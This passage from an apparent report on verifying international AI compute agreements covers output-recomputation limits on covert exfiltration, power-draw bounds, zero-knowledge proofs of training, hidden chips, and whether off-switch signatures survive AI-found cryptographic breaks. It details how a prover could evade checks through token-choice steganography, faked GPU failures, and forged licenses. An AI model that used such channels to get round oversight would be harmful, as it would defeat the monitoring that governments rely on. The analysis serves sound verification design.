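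*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes measuring how much room the replies leave for such messages. The verifier's equipment records hashes of the encrypted traffic, and the prover must show that an approved computation would have predicted a randomly chosen output. A token that the computation predicts with certainty can't hide anything, but if two tokens are equally likely, the prover's choice between them can hide one bit. The prover could rerun the computation on its own chips inside an enclosure the verifier controls, or the verifier could rerun it inside one the prover controls. A proof that keeps the data secret could replace both arrangements.

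Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the verifier must also know the random numbers used. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied how much data an attacker could still hide in a model's output. A freely chosen token can hold about 17 bits, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate from that paper's results that checking would reduce this to about 0.1 bits per token.

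That is still a lot of information for a large cluster. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, they could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the prover controls every answer. Some companies limit how much data their servers can send out. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out in a summary of their research that text is hard to restrict, because inference servers exist to produce it. (Inference means running a trained model to answer prompts.)

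Other leaks are much smaller. For example, the prover could pretend that a GPU had failed partway through an answer and use the stopping point as a code. A 200,000-GPU cluster has about 96 real failures a day. If each could hide 13 bits, the prover could send about 1,200 bits a day without causing more failures than usual. Sending a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 18 million years.

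### Work whose results stay inside

A gateway makes it harder to smuggle out the results of secret work but doesn't prevent the work. A prover could train a model inside the cluster and have someone carry it out on a disk. The verifier therefore needs guards or cameras to watch who enters and what equipment they touch. The prover might also send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate them.

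Memory wipes would make it harder to keep a half-trained model. They work like Monfared and colleagues' memory test, but the random data fills all the memory in a group of machines, so a prover who passes has no room left for secret weights. Cankaya estimates that wiping the fast memory of several hundred chips would take tens of minutes and wiping their solid-state drives would take hours. Both would interrupt normal work.

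The verifier can also compare the declared work with what the machines could have done. Suppose a site has 100,000 GPUs that could together perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day, and its owner declares 5 × 10²⁴. If electricity readings suggest that the true total was between 4.8 and 6 × 10²⁴, the owner could have hidden up to 10²⁴ operations that day, enough to reach the EU's threshold in ten days. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit of this kind on hidden work from a record of power use, even if the operator is trying to deceive the verifier. The limit can help only if the declared figure is right, because an owner can make room for secret work by exaggerating the declared work.

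*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests how well these methods would have to work. To be confident that checking inference would slow training substantially, its author would want at least one of the following:

- The verifier can account for more than 95% of the computation.
- The verifier wipes the machines' memory every few minutes.
- Recomputing outputs leaves less than 0.01% of their capacity for hidden messages.

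The author knew of no demonstration that had reached any of these levels. Cankaya's wipes take too long to repeat every few minutes. The estimate of 0.1 bits out of 17 is about 0.6%, or roughly 60 times the third target. Even if a verifier could account for 95% of the computing at the 100,000-GPU site, the rest would be enough to reach 10²⁵ operations in 23 days. These targets are meant to slow training, so they may be too loose to enforce a fixed limit.

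Another ICML paper, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, instead proposes tests to show that a data center's work consists of separate pieces. The answer to one customer's prompt doesn't depend on the answers to millions of others, whereas each step of a training run builds on all the earlier ones. The paper argues that no large training run could pass the tests, even with an algorithm designed to cheat. The verifier would not need to see confidential information or stop the data center from answering prompts.

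### Repeating a calculation exactly

Most of these checks work best if the same inputs always give exactly the same output. But GPUs often give slightly different results, because they round as they go and don't always add numbers in the same order. Suppose a chip keeps only four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. In a language model, such a difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens comes next. If the verifier accepts either token, the prover can use the choice to hide information.

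Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that common inference software gives repeatable results without slower settings if it avoids a type of operation whose order depends on timing. The verifier then needs a record of everything that affects rounding, including the GPU type, the software versions and how many requests the GPU processed together. Cankaya also reproduced results exactly with software that imitates several NVIDIA GPUs, so the auditing room may not need the same hardware as the prover. The imitation is slow, but only a small sample needs to be repeated.

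Training is harder to make repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that making training repeatable added 1.6% to 8.2% to the cost for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. The cost could be much higher for runs that split each layer of the model among several GPUs, because the settings that make traffic between those GPUs repeatable reduce its speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software to avoid this slowdown.

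Even repeatable software can't prevent hardware errors. GPUs occasionally produce a wrong number without warning, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a training run of 10 million GPU-hours. An honest prover will therefore sometimes fail a check, and a dishonest one could blame a false record on such an error. If one record in 100,000 had an innocent error, a verifier who checked 2,995 records a day would find such an error about once a month. Cankaya warns that treating every mismatch as a violation would soon destroy an agreement, and that excusing too many would weaken deterrence. The parties would need to measure the normal error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate failures.

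### Proving the work without revealing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* could replace the auditing room. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the prover could show that it knows a set of weights with a given hash, and that those weights produce a given answer from a given prompt, while keeping the weights secret.

Making these proofs takes far more computing than doing the work they verify. One system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. The GPU could process those tokens in less than a second without a proof.

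Sampling keeps the amount of computation manageable. In the working paper, Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the fleet of 200,000, could make about 11,000 of these proofs a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests were false, but that could still mean nearly 4.8 million false requests a day. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation. That estimate extends a trend far beyond the model sizes on which zkLLM's developers measured it.

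A proof of training has to cover many more calculations. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated the overhead at about 500,000 times the training itself. They think a different design could reduce the developer's overhead during training to 2–10%. Before training begins, the developer commits to the training data, the model's design and its starting weights. During training, its GPUs hash some of the intermediate results at every step. The auditor can then choose a step and ask for proof that the developer carried it out correctly.

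The proof covers only some of the numbers in that step. For most of the large matrix multiplications, the auditor picks 4,605 entries of the result at random. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 10²⁰, by the same formula as for false records. Even with this sampling, proving one step for a model with 405 billion parameters would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours, by the paper's figures. A large run can have millions of steps, so the auditor could test only a tiny share of them.

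The proofs could also enforce a limit on computation. The developer would declare a maximum number of operations at the start, and each proof would include a running total. Once the total exceeded the maximum, the developer could no longer make valid proofs for that run. But a developer could still leave a second run undeclared, or invent a consistent set of records for training that never happened, so the design also needs network taps to show that the recorded data travelled between the machines.

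Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a version ready for use could take about three years, compared with six to ten for specially designed chips. They list 13 problems to solve first. One is to prove a complete training step, with the GPU's real rounding, for a model with at least a million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the whole method. The first version would also exclude reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their parameters for each token, both increasingly important in the most advanced AI.

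### Links between sites and hidden chips

Network taps are easiest to use on inference, because the traffic is mostly text. The chips in a training run exchange far more data. The verifier could place the whole training cluster behind one set of taps, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that large training runs increasingly span several data centers. Every link between the sites would need a tap, and different companies or countries might control different links. The verifier would also have to combine records from sites whose clocks are slightly out of sync.

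A speed limit on these links could help where the declared work is inference. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes. Sending them to another site at 100 megabytes a second would take more than two hours, and ordinary training methods exchange updates of a similar size at every step. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* treats such limits as a complement to taps, but also points to research on training methods that need less communication. The limit would have to be lowered as those methods improve.

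The gateway also doesn't limit what a prover can hide in incoming data. Customers can write anything in a prompt, so the operators of a secret site could disguise new weights or instructions as ordinary requests.

None of these methods covers chips that the verifier doesn't know about. A secret site with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could reach the EU's threshold in less than 12 days while the declared sites passed every audit. Shavit proposes an international directory to track each AI chip from the factory to its owner and through every later sale. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips, so counting new ones may be practical. Finding chips already sold would be harder. Shavit noted that there were hundreds of thousands of them, and that governments might be unable to locate many.

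## Will the cryptography outlast the chips that depend on it?

The off-switch in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* works only if nobody can calculate the controller's private key from the public key inside every chip. The factory builds that public key, and the circuit that checks signatures with it, into the chip's wiring. Neither the owner nor the controller can replace the key, so if somebody learns to forge the signatures, the chips will accept forged licenses for as long as they work.

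### What a forger could do

Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a common signature method based on elliptic curves. With a typical 256-bit key, the best published attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far too many to carry out. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could find the private key much faster. Such machines are still in development. ECDSA would also become insecure if someone discovered a similarly fast method for ordinary computers.

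Suppose an attacker calculates the controller's private key in 2032. The attacker can then sign a license for any nonce from any chip that holds the matching public key. Putting 10,000 security blocks on each chip doesn't help, because every ECDSA block accepts the same forged signature. Physical attacks must defeat chips one at a time, but this attack would unlock the whole fleet with a single calculation. If the attacker published the key, every chip owner could sign their own licenses.

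The controller could not revoke a stolen ability to sign licenses. Intel can tell verifiers to stop accepting a leaked attestation key, but the security blocks have no way to receive that kind of instruction. Refusing to sign licenses would no longer stop anyone. Separate keys for different batches of chips wouldn't help, because a method that breaks one ECDSA key would break the others too.

Splitting the key among several governments wouldn't help much either. With a threshold signature, the attacker could calculate the whole private key from the one public key, without any of the shares. With separate signatures under a 3-of-5 rule, the attacker would have to do the calculation three times, once for each key.

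A forged license can only add to a chip's allowance, so a forger could not use one to shut down anyone's chips, and honest owners could keep working.

A secret break could be worse than a public one. Petrie's threat model includes states that know of unpublished cryptographic weaknesses. Such a state could keep requesting genuine licenses for its declared work and forge extra ones for undeclared work, so the controller's records would look normal.

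### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat.

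The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use. He gave no details but said it was within the range of scenarios the agency had considered, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the algorithms. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

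None of these announcements named an algorithm, so a chip designer can't tell whether ECDSA is at risk. The affected cryptography might protect secrecy, signatures or something else. The announcements do show that AI can find weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on, and that the public may not learn which algorithm has failed until some time after the discovery.

The NSA also told the owners and suppliers of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, with special attention to firmware signatures and hardware *roots of trust*, the parts of a device that check everything else. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the agency warned that the algorithms these use may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime, and that buyers who ignore this may later have to replace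 the hardware. Petrie's wired key is an extreme case.

The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that nobody can fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. That advice suits an owner who fears forged messages, but not one who would welcome them as a way to run unlicensed computation.

### How long the algorithm has to last

Developers can change the cryptography in software quickly, but changing it in chips takes longer. Whitehouse said that 70% of internet traffic in Britain already had post-quantum protection, according to CNA. Ansari cites an estimate that developing on-chip controls and getting them into enough chips would take 5.5 to eight years. If the last of those chips then work for five years, the signature method has to remain secure for 10.5 to 13 years after the designers choose it. For a project that starts in January 2027,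 that period would end between mid-2037 and the end of 2039.

Governments want to finish replacing the older algorithms before then. The NCSC's target is 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest. In the United States, new commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and by 2030 agencies will phase out older systems that can't run them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.

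These deadlines make ECDSA a poor choice as the only signature scheme on a chip that can't be updated, even though they aren't predictions of when it will fail.

### Which post-quantum signature?

NIST has standardised two post-quantum signature methods that could replace ECDSA in a license. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA uses only a hash function.

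The NSA has chosen ML-DSA for general use. In slides, Stern (2026) lists ML-DSA-87, the version with the highest security level, and says the agency expects no major changes to its list during the transition.

AI has also been used to attack lattice cryptography, however. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-DSA. The algorithm beats earlier methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, found that the algorithm would need vastly more computation to break the actual standard than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. OpenAI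 and Anthropic say this result is unrelated to the weaknesses they announced on 5 December.

The panel still expects researchers to improve the algorithm soon, but is uncertain whether any improvement will make the real standard easier to break. Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind that ML-DSA uses, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). This is a reason for a website to adopt ML-DSA and be ready to replace it, but a chip with ML-DSA in its wiring can't switch to another algorithm.

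Confidence in a newer signature method can fall quickly. HAWK, another lattice-based method, was a candidate for standardisation when Anthropic researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakened it, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) reports that the attack recovers keys from a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours. No production system was affected, but a chip maker that had already built HAWK into its locks would have had no way to fix them.

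The case for SLH-DSA is that it depends only on a hash function, which ECDSA and ML-DSA also depend on because they hash the message before signing it. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Justin Drake, a researcher at the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a similar argument after Anthropic's announcement and invited other blockchains to skip lattice-based signatures.

One-time keys also need only a hash function, but they require less of it than hash commitments do. They are secure as long as nobody can work back from a hash to the secret number behind it. Hash commitments also require that nobody can find two records with the same hash. With the old hash function MD5, for example, researchers have been able to make two inputs with the same hash since 2004, but there is no publicly known practical way to recover an unknown input from its hash.

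A quantum computer would speed up the search for a one-time key, but far less than it would speed up an attack on ECDSA. With 128-bit keys and a list of 43,800 hashes in the chip, finding one key would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ sequential steps, or about 2,200 years at a million steps a second. Using 256-bit keys would multiply that time by about 18 billion billion and add only 16 bytes to each message.

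### The size of a license

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than ECDSA signatures. The table uses the signature sizes in NIST's standards and assumes that each of a chip's 10,000 blocks receives its own license. It leaves out the few extra bytes that state the allowance.

| Method | Bytes per license | One renewal of one chip | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 256-bit | 64 | 640 kilobytes | Elliptic curves |
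| ML-DSA-44, lowest security level | 2,420 | 24 megabytes | Structured lattices |
| ML-DSA-87, highest security level | 4,627 | 46 megabytes | Structured lattices |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 7,856 | 79 megabytes | A hash function |
| One-time keys, 256-bit | 32 | 320 kilobytes | A hash function |

A site with 100,000 chips would have to receive about 2.4 terabytes at each renewal if it used the smallest ML-DSA signatures, compared with 64 gigabytes if it used ECDSA. Receiving the 2.4 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take a little over three minutes.

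Signing only the root of a hash tree of each chip's nonces would avoid most of this traffic and most of the signing. The chip produced the nonces, so its ordinary circuits can rebuild the tree and give each block the hashes it needs. Only one signature has to come from outside, and it takes up 2,420 bytes with ML-DSA-44 or 7,856 with SLH-DSA. The ordinary circuits don't have to be trustworthy, because a block will reject its license if the hashes are wrong.

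Hash trees also make SLH-DSA practical for the controller, because it can sign once per chip each day instead of once per block. The smallest version of SLH-DSA needs about two million hashes to make a signature. For a million chips, signing every block separately would take thousands of processors, while signing once per chip would take some 25 million hashes a second, which one ordinary server could manage.

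The harder limit is space inside the blocks, because each block still has to do its own signature check. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block. Fast on-chip memory usually takes six transistors per bit, so storing one 2,420-byte signature would take about 116,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks, that is 1.5% of the transistors in an H100, before counting the circuits for lattice arithmetic. A block could save memory by processing the signature in pieces as it arrives, which works especially well for hash-based signatures. A designer could also use fewer, larger blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat.

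One-time keys would fit more easily, because a block needs only a hashing circuit and the last value of a hash chain. But unlike Petrie's random nonces, they require permanent memory that the owner can't roll back.

### Requiring several algorithms at once

A chip can use more than one cryptographic method. Petrie's mix of block designs would include some quantum-resistant ones, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations.

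A hybrid helps only if the chip requires every signature. Suppose ECDSA has a 10% chance of failing during the chip's life, ML-DSA has a 5% chance, and the failures are independent. If the chip requires both signatures, the chance that an attacker can forge a license is 0.5%. If it accepts either one, the chance is 14.5%, which is worse than using ECDSA alone. Accepting either signature keeps old licenses working during a migration, but an attacker then needs to break only the weaker method.

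The simplest way to require both ECDSA and ML-DSA signatures is for every block to check one of each. Petrie's mixed blocks can do the same with less circuitry in each block. If half the blocks use ECDSA and half use ML-DSA, a forger who has broken ECDSA can unlock only half of them, and the chip still produces wrong results. But this fails if the forger can rearrange a computation so that it passes only through ECDSA blocks, so the designers would have to check that every path crosses both kinds of block.

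The methods should also fail independently, as far as possible. Pairing ML-DSA with another lattice-based signature would give little protection against a general advance in lattice mathematics. Blocks that share a secret AES key with the controller rely on a different assumption, but an owner may be able to extract the key. In July, Anthropic's researchers also found a new attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard cipher, but it does not threaten AES as used in practice.

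Each added method also makes it more likely that a lost key or a faulty circuit will stop an honest owner's chip.

### Could a firmware update repair the lock?

In Petrie's earlier design for offline licensing, the license check is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could issue an update to replace ECDSA. FlexHEG's separate processor could change its algorithm in a similar way. The NSA wants equipment to have enough processing power and memory for such changes, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

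Updating the firmware relies on another signature. The chip's permanent start-up code has to check that the manufacturer signed the update, and no update can change the algorithm used for that check. If that algorithm is ECDSA and ECDSA is broken, a forger can sign firmware that has no license check.

The manufacturer can use a more conservative method for firmware because it signs firmware rarely. The NSA's list includes two hash-based methods for this purpose, LMS and XMSS, and Stern recommends a particular version of LMS. An LMS key is a hash tree built over a fixed number of one-time signing keys. With common settings, each signature takes up roughly one to two kilobytes, and one tree can be large enough for about a million signatures. That is plenty for firmware, but a controller signing one license a day for each of a million chips would use up such a tree in about a day.

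LMS also requires the signer to record which one-time keys it has used. If it signs two different messages with the same key, an attacker may be able to combine the signatures and forge one for a third message. The rollback problem therefore applies to the manufacturer too, since restoring the signing machine from an old backup could cause it to reuse keys and endanger the firmware of every chip. The manufacturer can avoid this by giving each backup machine its own part of the tree.

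Updatable firmware gives attackers more targets, even with a secure start-up check. They can steal the manufacturer's key, look for mistakes in the code that installs updates, or disturb the chip while it checks the firmware. Petrie designed the off-switch with many separate blocks to avoid such single points of failure.

An update also has to reach the chip. While ECDSA still works, the controller can give owners a strong reason to update by announcing that it will issue only ML-DSA licenses from a certain date. Chips without the update will stop when their last ECDSA licenses run out, but they will still accept new ones. An owner could put 5,000 of these chips in storage, wait until someone publishes a way to forge the signatures, and switch the chips back on with forged licenses. To prevent this, the controller would have to find and destroy the old chips, or make sure each one was updated,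 before the forgery method became known.
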